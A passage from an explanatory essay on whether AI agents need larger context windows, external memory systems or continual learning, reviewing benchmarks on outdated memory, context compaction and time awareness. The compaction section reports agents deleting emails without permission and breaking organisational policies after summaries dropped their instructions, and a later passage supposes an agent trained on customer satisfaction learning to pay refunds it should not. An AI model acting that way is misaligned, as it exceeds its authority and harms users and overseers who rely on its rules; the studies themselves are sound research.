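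Amodei replied that a sufficiently capable system would gather the same understanding quickly. It would use a computer as a person does to watch the earlier interviews, read what viewers wrote about them, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. He said limited skill at operating a computer was one of the things still holding this back. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a test of that skill, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a year and a quarter.

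Amodei also offered coding as a counterexample, saying that programmers seldom complain that Claude Code hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel thought this was because a codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took that as support for his view, because a model can get from its context window what a new employee might need six months to learn.

The exchange left Amodei and Patel closer to agreement than either man acknowledged. If a codebase is why agents do well at programming, learning from context works where people have written down most of what a newcomer needs. Patel's editors leave a record of their cuts, but probably not of the reasons for most of them. An agent could ask for those reasons, as Amodei proposed, and a patient employer might explain them. But it is unclear whether anyone can explain a sense of pacing well enough that the agent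 wouldn't need practice.

The coding evidence is also less firm than Amodei made it sound. Patel cited a study in which experienced developers believed AI tools had sped up their work on familiar code, when they had become about 20% less productive. Amodei said the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable, and estimated that coding models were then speeding up its work by 15–20% overall. The study tested tools that are now old, but it is still a reason to discount the impressions of satisfied users.

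Patel returned to the subject in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026). He imagines an endless line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each tries once, writes notes for the next student and leaves. He argues that no notes would ever let a later student play well on the first try, and that an AI that passes text files from one session to the next has the same limitation.

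This is a strong objection to short notes, and to relying on text for skills that are hard to put into words. It has less force against a window large enough to hold the whole record of earlier attempts, which is what Amodei has in mind. Much office work also depends on information that text conveys well. The refund agent needs the new policy and the customer's history, and practice would serve it no better than reading them. Patel's editor falls somewhere between the refund agent and the saxophonist.

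### How much experience fits in a window

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has estimated how large a window would have to be to hold months of work. It assumes an agent that records its work as two screenshots a second, at about 250 tokens each. That makes 500 tokens a second, so a million tokens last

1,000,000 ÷ 500 = 2,000 seconds,

or about 33 minutes. Epoch's alternative is to keep only words. If a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, which adds about 60,000 more, a day of work comes to roughly 100,000 tokens. The table applies both rates to larger windows.

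| Window | Screenshots | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 33 minutes | 10 working days |
| 10 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 100 working days |
| 100 million tokens | 56 hours, or seven 8-hour days | 1,000 working days, or about four years |

An editor's first six months are about 125 working days. Recorded as text, that is 12.5 million tokens, or 12.5 times the context window of Claude Opus 5. Recorded as two screenshots a second, it is 1.8 billion tokens, or 1,800 times that window. How far the window falls short therefore depends almost entirely on how much of a job text can capture. Text would be enough for the refund agent. An editor has to look at the footage, but probably not twice a second when nothing on the screen has changed.

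Cost is the most obvious obstacle. With the usual form of attention, a window 100 times longer needs a KV cache about 100 times larger. The harness also sends the whole history back at every step of a task. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. If that discount and the price per token stayed the same, each step with a full window of 100 million tokens would cost as much as reading 10 million new tokens, and a 40-step task would cost as much as reading 400 million. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window but chose not to release it because of its cost.

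Context windows have also grown more slowly than Epoch's trend implied. Epoch wrote that context lengths were growing 30-fold a year, a rate that would take a million-token window past 100 million in about 16 months. Its example of a modern model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a million-token window, and so does Opus 5, released in July 2026. Developers may have judged that customers wouldn't pay for more, which would fit Amodei's view that the limits are practical, though practical limits can last a long time.

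Larger windows would also require better training. Epoch expects reinforcement learning on long tasks to help models stay coherent, but a training attempt that takes weeks delays the next experiment by weeks. Epoch also warns that models can lose coherence well before their windows are full, so a model may be able to use less experience than its window can hold.

Epoch AI adds that somebody has to record the work and make the record available to the model, a condition that defenders of scale tend to overlook. In Qiu's terms, this is spending on context infrastructure, and a longer window does not reduce it. Epoch also suggests that a model might use idle time to condense and connect its recent experience, so that a window holds more of what matters. This may well be a good idea, but it is as much a design for a memory system as an argument for a longer window.

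### Letting the agent find the fact

Defenders of scale can accept that no model can reliably guess a policy it has never seen, because they expect the agent to look the policy up. In the earlier accuracy formula, they expect greater capability to raise both *q*, the chance that the agent obtains the fact, and *u*, the chance that it then acts correctly. In Amodei's video editor example, the system has a high *q* because it finds the information it lacks and asks people when the files don't contain it.

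There is some evidence that models do better when they choose what enters their context window. A harness normally puts the full result of every search or database query into the window. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, its BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. This was a change to the harness, but it let the model make a decision the harness had been making. Anthropic also moved Claude Code's detailed instructions for reviewing code out of the standing prompt and into files that the agent opens when it needs them.

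The more facts a case needs, the higher *q* must be. The coffee machine refund depends on four facts that the model's weights cannot contain. An agent that finds each fact independently with probability 0.9 finds all four only 66% of the time, and raising that probability to 0.99 brings the figure to 96%. A harness that puts all four in the prompt does better than either, so letting the agent search is useful mainly for tasks where nobody can predict which facts it will need.

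Search also can't find facts that nobody recorded. If the employee who granted the March exception never wrote it down, a good agent might ask the staff. That works for one video editor with one employer, but the staff of a shop with a thousand refund requests a day can't answer a question about each, so the system has to store the answers it gets.

### What the position must show

Qiu accepts the bitter lesson and draws a testable prediction from it. As models grow, hand-made methods of summarising and selecting context should often lose value, but methods of acquiring and storing current facts should remain valuable for tasks that depend on those facts. The deletions at Anthropic fit the first part of this prediction. Anyone who claims that scale is enough in any stronger sense would have to show that methods of acquiring and storing facts will lose value even for those tasks, or that they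 will soon become so routine that they no longer affect which agents work well.

Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same plain harness, with a search tool, a file system and a way to ask questions, and comparing each with the best purpose-built system running the same model. If the argument is right, the performance gap should shrink towards zero with each generation, including on tasks like the bank's, where the facts are spread across hundreds of private documents. Anthropic's BrowseComp series keeps the compaction setup fixed while the model changes, but it doesn't include a purpose-built system for comparison.

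In the interview, Patel set a different test for Amodei's claim about context. He asked when he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds, or between early 2027 and early 2029. If AI editors pass by then with fixed weights and a long record in the context window, Amodei was right that continual learning was unnecessary. If they pass only after developers find a way to keep updating the weights, scaling will have helped a great deal, but the two ingredients will not have been enough.

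Loading the long record would also have to be worth the cost. Even with a model that makes perfect use of 100 million tokens, the shop would have no reason to pay to load years of correspondence into every call if one cheap database query could find the March exception.

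## The argument for better architecture, around the model or inside it

Developers who think agents need better architecture fall into two camps with little in common, one working around the model and the other inside it. In the refund case, builders of memory systems would improve the shop's records, while supporters of a different kind of model would want an agent that learns how the shop does things. By Qiu's accounting, better records require spending only on context infrastructure, but changing the weights also requires more spending on training.

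People who want the model itself to learn tend to compare a store of notes to Patel's saxophone class, in which students pass on written advice and nobody practises. Those who build around the model reply that a business can read and correct the notes, and can test an agent that doesn't change from day to day.

### How a memory system works

A memory system is a store outside the model, with rules for what to add, change and remove, and what to bring back into the context window. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one called StateMem, whose steps are easy to follow.

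In the first step, writing, a language model turns anything worth keeping into short notes after each message. Each note has an identifier, its content, a hard or soft priority, its source, and links to any notes it depends on. When the shop delivers the coffee machine, the system might write "delivered on 23 September" and "cash refund possible until 23 October", and link the second note to the first and to the 30-day rule.

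Updating comes next. On 7 October the shop announces its new policy, and the model marks the 30-day rule as superseded. Ordinary code then follows the links and flags every note that depended on the old rule. Without this, the store would hold the correct policy next to a wrong conclusion from the previous one. By 14 October, the store might look like this:

| Note | Written | Status on 14 October |
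|---|---|---|
| Cash refunds within 30 days | January | Superseded |
| Cash for 14 days, store credit from day 15 to day 30 | 7 October | Active |
| Coffee machine delivered on 23 September | 23 September | Active |
| Cash refund possible until 23 October | 23 September | Needs rechecking |
| Goodwill exception used | March | Active |

Some facts also have to expire, and systems differ on how. *FadeMem* (2026) weakens an old memory when a newer one contradicts it, multiplying its strength by

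exp(−ρ · clip((τ_new − τ_old) / W, 0, 1)),

where the τ's are the dates of the two memories, W is a number of days, ρ sets the force of the effect, and "clip" keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. With ρ = 1 and W = 30, a rule more than a month older than its replacement keeps 37% of its strength, and a rule only a week older keeps 79%. This may suit a person's tastes, which drift. It suits a refund policy badly, because the old rule is void on the day the shop replaces it, however new it was. The goodwill exception needs yet another treatment. It counts in full until March 2027 and then stops counting, so a plain expiry date works better than fading.

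The last step is retrieval. StateMem gives the model all its active notes, with their flags, and the model works out the answer from them. A system with a larger store has to search it. Keyword methods such as BM25 favour texts that share rare words with the query, while dense retrieval converts texts into lists of numbers and returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. Neither method checks whether a text is still true. The shop's old and new policies use nearly the same words, so a search that finds one will probably find both.

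### When the old fact comes back too

Giving a model an outdated fact alongside the current one can make it much less accurate. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models sets of four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. One statement might credit *The Marriage of Figaro* to Pierre Beaumarchais and a later one to Thomas Kyd, which made Kyd the right answer. When the input held the latest statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated one, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger and newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors across the two models, the model gave the outdated answer.

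The gap between the two models gives some support to the case for scaling. The outdated answer was also often true in the real world, so the models' training may have led them to it as much as the old note did. Training would influence the refund agent in the same way if the shop's old policy resembled most other shops' policies.

One remedy is to have an explicit rule, instead of the model, pick the current fact. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) tests this with a pipeline in which the model only lists the candidate facts. On questions that need a single fact, the pipeline beat its baseline by 10.8 points on average. But changing only the step that picks the fact gained 2 points on average and none on the longest histories, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the model gather the evidence before it answers. Questions that chain several facts together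 remained hard, and GPT-4o answered 41% of them correctly.

"The newest note wins" is also a bad rule when two reports simply disagree. Suppose the courier's record gives 23 September as the coffee machine's arrival date, but the customer says it arrived on 30 September. If she is right, she is on day 14 and gets cash. A system that overwrites the earlier report would hide the disagreement from the shop. *MoM* (2026) covers 140 such conflicts, each settled by a later check. A system that kept both reports, flagged the conflict and recorded the outcome gave the right answer afterwards in 97.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% for a store of raw notes.

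### Tests of outdated memory

People often don't say that a fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who tells his assistant that he cycles to work and, months later, that he has broken his leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes. *STALE* has 400 scenarios like this, inside histories of up to 150,000 tokens, with three questions on each. For the cyclist, one question asks directly whether he still rides to work. Another asks for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks for a commute plan without mentioning the bicycle or the leg.

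The best plain model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When the old and new messages concerned the same attribute, such as where the user lives, Gemini spotted the change 92% of the time if asked outright, but rejected a question based on the old fact only 30% of the time. Changes in one matter that affected another, like the broken leg, were harder on all three questions. A customer who writes "since I have 30 days to get my money back" gives the refund agent the same kind of outdated premise, perhaps innocently.

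Adding a memory system mostly made things worse. Chao and colleagues ran five existing systems on the small model GPT-4o mini, and four scored below the 8.7% the model scored with the history in its context window. The best, LightMem, reached 17.8%. Its searches returned the new evidence for 77.5% of the first two kinds of question, so missing information explains only part of the failure. When new evidence arrived, the old note was among the three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of these old notes for an update and kept the rest alongside the new ones.

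Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides when it saves new information whether each affected note still holds, and also looks for related notes that the change might undermine. On the same GPT-4o mini it scored 68.0%. This is good evidence that a system should settle conflicts before anyone asks a question, though CUPMem's designers also wrote the test. CUPMem did poorly on the indirect questions, such as the request for a commute plan, scoring 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change. Gemini without any memory system scored 71% and 55%. Some scenarios are debatable. In one, the user finds a scorpion in his boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is expected to conclude that he has left Portland. A sensible assistant might ask whether he was on holiday.

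The StateMemBench test by Fan and colleagues states every change openly. Its 234 scenarios run over many sessions, but most are about 3,000 tokens long and the rest are at most 15,000, so the size of the context window is not the obstacle. The scenarios are difficult because values change and other values depend on them. For example, a research team might hire outside annotators based on one headcount and then revise the headcount. The scoring separates answers that reflect the current state from answers that reflect the old one.

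With the full history in its input, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 14.9% right. The best existing retrieval or memory system reached 20.5% on that model, and StateMem reached 36.3%. Marking notes as superseded helped most, raising the score from 17.4% to 29.8%. StateMem scored slightly higher, at 37.3%, without the code that follows links between notes. On the weaker Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23.3%, about the same as the 22.4% scored by GraphRAG, a system that organises text as a network of linked facts.

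The most awkward result for people who build memory stores came from a prompt that gave the model the transcript and told it to write out the history of each relevant value, in order, before answering. With this prompt, DeepSeek scored between 68% and 75% on a 60-question sample, whichever memory system supplied the search results. On Qwen, the prompt roughly doubled the score of StateMem itself. Since the prompt added no knowledge, the models must already have had most of the ability to track changes. Developers could train them to do this unprompted, as defenders of scale expect, but a store would still be necessary once the transcript no longer fit in the context window.

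Both models were cheap, and Fan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning for these tests. They also concede that StateMem follows much the same logic as the traps in the test, and they treat its lead as an upper bound.

### What a summary leaves out

A long job fills the context window however good the notes are, and the harness then compacts the history into a summary. Suppose the shop states its new store credit policy at the start of a session, and the agent then works through hundreds of messages. The summary will probably list the customers who are still waiting. If it omits the policy, the agent can rely only on its general idea of what shops do.

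In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced a reported accident of this kind. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails without permission afterwards in 30. In 28 of those, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13. Across three kinds of task, the summaries they tested kept only 17% of such instructions on average.

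Compaction probably poses the greatest risk to an organisation's own rules. *Governance Decay* (2026) found that no model broke a policy it could see, but 30% of runs broke one after the context was compacted into a summary once. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for policies specific to one organisation and by only 6 for safety norms that models learn in training, as one would expect if an agent falls back on its training when a rule disappears. Restoring the policy to the same summary brought violations back to zero.

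The accident with the emails involved an open model, gpt-oss-120b. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger models on long research and programming jobs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however early the harness compacted their histories, but the scores did not reflect the loss of some instructions. One test, which asks the agent to rebuild a program from scratch, sets three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of these rules, and by the tenth about two were missing, although the summary prompt asked for constraints to be kept.

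Agents could finish the work anyway because their files were still on disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In 44 real programming sessions, the summaries lost 6% of the user's requirements for the product but about 36% of the instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. A team that checks only whether its agent finishes its tasks would miss this loss.

Better models lose fewer rules. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. But the architectural remedy is simple and doesn't require a new model. Wang and colleagues extracted the user's instructions into a separate list and attached it to every summary, which kept over 90% of them. The refund agent would only need to reload the current policy after each compaction.

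### Why new training erases old skills

Memory systems suit facts that somebody can write down. Supporters of continual learning want the model's weights to hold the kind of knowledge an employee picks up over a year and couldn't easily put into notes. Amodei doubts that agents need this. If they do, the obvious method is to keep training the model, perhaps every night on the day's cases.

The trouble is that the same weights serve every skill. A training step changes the weights θ to

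θ − ε g_new,

where ε is a small step size and g_new, the gradient, lists how fast the error on the new examples rises as each weight increases. If g_old is the same list for the model's earlier tasks, the step changes the error on those tasks by approximately

−ε (g_old · g_new).

The product in brackets is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. If it is positive, the old tasks improve along with the new one. If it is negative, they get worse. For example, if a model has two weights, with g_old = (2, 1), g_new = (−3, 1) and ε = 0.01, the product is −6 + 1 = −5, so the error on the old tasks rises by 0.05 while the error on the new task falls by 0.10. In ordinary training, old examples are mixed with the new ones and correct the weights. A nightly run on refund cases has no old examples to do this. Researchers call the resulting loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting.

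Several methods partly prevent a model from forgetting old skills as it learns new ones. Developers can mix old examples into each training run, which takes more computation as those examples accumulate. They can penalise changes to weights that matter for old skills, which leaves less room for new ones. They can also freeze the original model and train a small add-on for each job, but the harness must then choose the right one. Nested Learning, a 2025 proposal from researchers at Google, updates some parts of a model often and others rarely, so that the slower parts can preserve what the model already knows.

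Even so, a model's weights are not a good place to store the shop's refund policy. A clerk can replace one line in a database in a minute. Training a new rule into a model takes many examples, and the old rule may resurface when a customer phrases the question unusually.

### A memory that learns while the model reads

Another approach is to confine the learning to one part of the model. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine ordinary attention over a limited stretch of text with a memory module, a small neural network whose own weights change as the model reads. The module learns to recall a value when it receives a key, and its error on each new input measures how surprising that input is. Its update rule is

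S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − γ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = (1 − α_t) M_{t−1} + S_t.

M_t is the memory after input x_t, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the recall error. S_t is the accumulated surprise, and η_t sets how much surprise carries over from earlier inputs, so that the memory also takes in what follows a surprising moment. γ_t sets how strongly the new input counts, and α_t sets how much of the old memory fades. The model adjusts η_t, γ_t and α_t as it reads.

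To see how the rule works, suppose the memory M is a single number, the shop's cash refund period in days, and the error is (M − v)² when the text gives the period as v. M starts at 30, and the agent reads that the period is now 14. The gradient is 2 × (30 − 14) = 32. With γ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and no fading, S is −8 and M moves to 22. At a second mention, the gradient is 16, S is −4 − 4 = −8, and M reaches 14. At a third, the gradient is zero, but the surprise carried over from earlier mentions would move M to 10 unless the model lowered η.

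After one mention, the memory therefore holds 22 days, which was never the shop's policy. A real module has many weights and can keep facts apart much better, but nobody can open it and find the line with the refund period, or delete one customer's record and be confident that it is gone. This is a serious drawback for a business that has to explain its decisions.

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans models beat ordinary models with the same context window and were competitive with models that could attend to the whole input. They also scaled to more than two million tokens in tests of finding one fact in a long text. The Titans models tested had fewer than a billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies use for agents.

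They also released no code with the paper, which made the results hard to check. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the design on a small scale. The memory module helped consistently. On film recommendations, for example, it raised a standard ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, though an established model still did slightly better. Di Nepi and colleagues then froze everything except the memory and kept updating it. After 50 passes through the data, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made them worse. Their longest inputs had 512 tokens, so these results are weak evidence about Titans at full size. They do suggest that a model can't easily learn new things by updating its memory alone.

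This also may not count as learning. *ATLAS* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, argues that typically no lasting skill carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared, and that "test time memorization" is a better name than training. If so, Titans is more an alternative to long context windows and compaction than to an employee's experience. To remember customers between sessions, the shop would have to save a separate copy of the module for each one, because a shared copy could mix up their records.

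### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in 2025 to start a company devoted to world models, thinks that the main gap lies elsewhere. He argues that a language model learns to continue text, and that text is a thin record of the physical world. A system that plans needs to predict what will happen if it acts. In a design he published in 2022, an encoder turns the present situation into a compact description s_t, and a trained predictor estimates the next one from a possible action a_t:

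s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).

The system runs the predictor forward over several possible sequences of actions, scores the final states and chooses the sequence with the best result. LeCun wants it to predict a description of the scene, not every pixel or word, because most details are unpredictable and irrelevant to the plan.

A planner that predicted the order's state after each step could have prevented the mistake in *τ-bench*, where a retail agent exchanged only a keyboard and so made it impossible to exchange the thermostat. But a shop doesn't need a learned model for this, because its software already determines exactly what each action does, and an agent could try the exchange on a copy of the order. Learned predictors are more useful where no such software exists, as in handling objects. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot data, and reported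 success rates of 65–80% when robot arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings.

LeCun has also argued that language models are bound to drift off course. If each step has an independent chance *e* of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − e)^n, which is about 37% for a 1% error rate and 100 steps. But agents can often notice a failed test and go back, so errors are not independent and some can be corrected. Anthropic's account of Opus 4.6 working coherently for over two hours also counts against the stronger forms of the argument.

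A world model predicts the next state from the present one, so the agent would still have to get the present state, including which policy applies, from the shop's records.

### Learning from experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, made the broadest case for a different kind of learner in a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience. They think developers are running short of high-quality human data, and that a system trained on human writing will struggle to go beyond what people already know. They want agents that act over months or years and are rewarded for real-world results rather than a person's opinion of their answers. A health assistant, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated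 about 100 million more, each checked by software.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, and that they have no goal that makes one outcome better than another. He accepted that they gain from huge amounts of computation, but expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. In his view, language models may be the next example of the bitter lesson. A defender of scale can fairly reply that developers already use large-scale reinforcement learning before release, so today's agents learn from the results of their actions, though not while in use.

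Qiu points out that experience can both train the weights and go straight into the context as information about the present case. Both uses require infrastructure that collects and stores the experience, so this camp needs the records that the other camp builds. On the first day of the new refund policy, the agent has no experience of it and has to read the policy.

Silver and Sutton chose examples with clear rewards, but a shop has nothing like a proof checker to score its agent's answers. If it rewarded the agent for satisfied customers, the agent might well learn to pay cash on day 21 because doing so ends the conversation pleasantly. Testing would not reliably catch this. With fixed weights, every copy of a model is the same, so a developer who finds a fault in one can correct it in all of them. If each shop's copy learned from its own customers, the developer would have a different model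 for every client, and last month's test results might no longer apply to any of them. The shop could still have its payment tool refuse cash after day 14, as Gu would recommend, and such a limit would matter more for an agent that kept learning than for one with fixed weights.

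## Whether agents lack the time or fail to use it

Today's date is the easiest piece of deployment state to supply, since a harness can print it at the top of every input. Experiments show that this often helps but often isn't enough. Many of them compare several models on the same task, so they also give evidence on whether a better model would solve the problem without help from the harness.

### An appointment that has passed

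*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, by researchers at several Chinese universities and the retailer JD.com, tests agents on conversations that a user leaves and resumes later. On 1 March 2026, for example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May. The agent's notes record the appointment, the instructions to fast and bring a confirmation form, an unrelated invitation on another date, and the user's plan to rest that night and carry on the next day. The user then comes back and asks how to plan the evening, given what the agent knows.

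On 5 May the agent should talk about fasting and an early night. By 5 June the appointment is a month in the past, and the notes don't show whether the user went. The agent should stop mentioning the preparations and either suggest a quiet evening or ask what happened. The researchers kept the conversation identical and changed only a simulated clock, which the agent could read by calling a tool. They collected 940 answers from five models, using 14 to 19 kinds of event, including visa interviews and thesis defences.

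They also checked whether the models could do the arithmetic. On 70 direct questions, such as whether a given date had passed, four of the five models got 69 or 70 right. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, got 57.

Those four models also write out their reasoning before they answer. They called the clock in 157 of 168 cases when the request left out the date, but in only 30 of 168 when the request included it. They evidently could detect when they needed the time. But after the event date had passed, 42 of the 92 answers from models that had called the clock still treated the event as upcoming. In the earlier accuracy formula, these models had a high *q* and a low *u*.

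In the clearest example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the clock on 5 June and wrote in its reasoning that the 6 May appointment was a month in the past. It then told the user to write down the time of the appointment, check the clinic's location and go to bed early to try again tomorrow. In 116 of the 346 answers where the model had the date, from any source, and its reasoning was visible, it wrote that the event date had passed and still advised the user to prepare.

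A longer absence did not make the mistake less likely. When the researchers inserted the clock reading themselves, 18 of 93 answers were wrong after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. They suspect that the words "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes partly cause the mistake, because a model can read them as referring to the day of the new question. A memory system could avoid this by replacing "tomorrow" with a date when it saves the note, but the experiment didn't test that.

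### Which repair worked on which model

The researchers then supplied the time in increasingly explicit forms. Putting the current date in the user's request cut the number of wrong answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. Inserting a completed clock call cut it from 73 to 32 in 124 pairs. Adding a note that gave the current date and the event date, and stated that the event date had passed, cut wrong answers from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs.

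The table shows how many answers after the event date treated the event as upcoming.

| Model | Agent must call the clock | Date in the request | Clock reading inserted | Told that the date has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
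| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

Whether agents lack the time or fail to use it therefore depends on the model. qwen3-vl-plus lacked the time, since it never called the clock after the event date but almost stopped making the mistake once the date was in its input. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed to use it. The model called the clock in 27 of 28 cases, and it still got 27 of 38 answers wrong when the researchers inserted the reading for it.

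Accuracy on direct questions about dates did not predict any of this. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered all 70 correctly. qwen3-vl-plus got only 1 of 14 right when asked whether a date had passed, yet it behaved sensibly in conversation once it had the date. A developer who chooses a model by quizzing it about dates could easily pick the wrong one.

Defenders of scaling can point to the two DeepSeek models. After calling the clock, V4-Flash erred in 20 of 24 cases and its successor, V4.1-Flash, in 0 of 21, with the same harness and prompts. A company that had written code to compare dates for V4-Flash could have deleted it after the upgrade. This is good evidence that a newer model can fix the mistake, but weak evidence that a larger one would, because the researchers don't report what DeepSeek changed between the versions or how large either model is. Qwen3.5-397B, the only model with its size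 in its name, has 397 billion parameters and erred in 19 of 23 cases after calling the clock.

People who prefer to improve the harness can point to the last column of the table. Doing one subtraction in ordinary code fixed every model, including the weakest. For the refund, the harness could add the line "The coffee machine arrived 21 days ago, and the period for cash refunds ended 7 days ago." This takes little work and is easy to check, and I expect most shops to do it whatever model they use.

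But the researchers' note also specified which of the two events in the stored notes mattered. Such a note, like a policy in the prompt, works only if somebody knows in advance what the agent will need. For a personal assistant with hundreds of notes, the harness could at most add an age to every dated record and leave the model to work out which ones matter.

The note also exposed a different mistake. Of the 189 answers from models told that the date had passed, 102 used wording that implied the event had taken place, such as a completed check-up. The count comes from a word list that also catches hedged phrases, so it probably overstates the problem. Still, a clock can't show whether the user kept the appointment, so the agent has to ask or somebody has to record it.

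The experiment has limits. The episodes are synthetic, in Chinese, and all end with the same question. A language model judged the answers, although a second model from another developer agreed with its main verdict on 366 of 379 answers. The verdict changed between runs in 13 of the 48 test cases that were repeated, so the counts for single models are rough. None of the five models is a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

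### When to look again

The appointment has an exact rule, because a date has either passed or it hasn't, but agents also need to judge when information they looked up earlier has become too old to trust. Suppose the customer with the coffee machine first writes on 6 October, and the agent looks up the refund policy, which still allows cash refunds for 30 days. She returns to the same conversation on 14 October. The old search result is still in the context window, but the agent should look up the policy again, because shops change their policies, though it doesn't need to recheck the delivery date.

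Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested 18 models on choices like this. Their test, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations, each in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before the user's last message. The subjects range from published regulations, which hardly change, to stock prices, which change by the second. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should call its tool again or answer from what it already had. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which people had a clear preference.

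A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it held back when they didn't. Guessing or calling the tool every time scores 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% with a timestamp on every message.

With timestamps, most models called tools more often whether or not people thought it necessary. Suppose, for illustration, that a model calls the tool in 30% of the cases where people want it and 20% of the cases where they don't. It is right in 30% of the first group and 80% of the second, so it scores (30 + 80) ÷ 2 = 55%. If timestamps raise the call rates to 60% and 50%, it scores (60 + 50) ÷ 2, which is also 55%. The model calls the tool more often but is no better at distinguishing cases that need a call, such as a stock price, from those that don't, such as a regulation.

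Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time. Explicit reasoning didn't help much. In the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, fewer than 4% of the reasoning traces contained a timestamp. Stating the length of the gap also brought little improvement. An agent that knows eight days have passed still has to judge whether a refund policy is likely to have changed in that time. Training can supply this kind of general knowledge about the world, so defenders of scaling have good reason to expect progress here.

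Attempts to fix the problem support them only in part. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time did almost nothing. A longer prompt with rules and examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably, but most other models little or not at all. Training worked far better. The researchers adjusted the weights of open models with up to 8 billion parameters to favour the choices people preferred, and all the models improved greatly on scenarios that were not in the training set. A small model can therefore learn most of this skill from the right examples, without more parameters.

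All 18 models are now old, and the test measures people's preferences, not whether the information had changed. The score also counts an unnecessary call and a missed one as equally bad, though for a shop an extra database query costs much less than a refund paid under the wrong policy.

### How long the agent's own work takes

Temporal grounding also includes knowing how long things take. An agent that divides a job among helpers has to guess which will finish in time, and an agent that promises a customer an answer "in a minute" has to guess how long the answer will take.

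Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long each of 68 tasks would take them, and then timed the work. The tasks ranged from a trivial program to a difficult one, and most models finished them in seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Their estimates correlated only loosely with the real durations, at 0.55 and 0.35. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters tended to guess too low, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the real durations.

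The models' time estimates were no better after a task was finished. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. In six longer jobs with tools, such as debugging a project or building a web page, estimates made beforehand were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for jobs that had run for ten minutes.

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. On 26 difficult pairs, the four models got between 46% and 58% right, about what guessing would get. In 11 of these pairs, the task with the harder label finished sooner. For example, a caching program labelled "hard" took 9.4 seconds and a logic puzzle labelled "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 got 2 of the 11 right. This result makes the models look worse than they are, because Garikaparthi chose the pairs so that the sensible rule that harder tasks take longer would fail. On random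 pairs, the models were almost always right.

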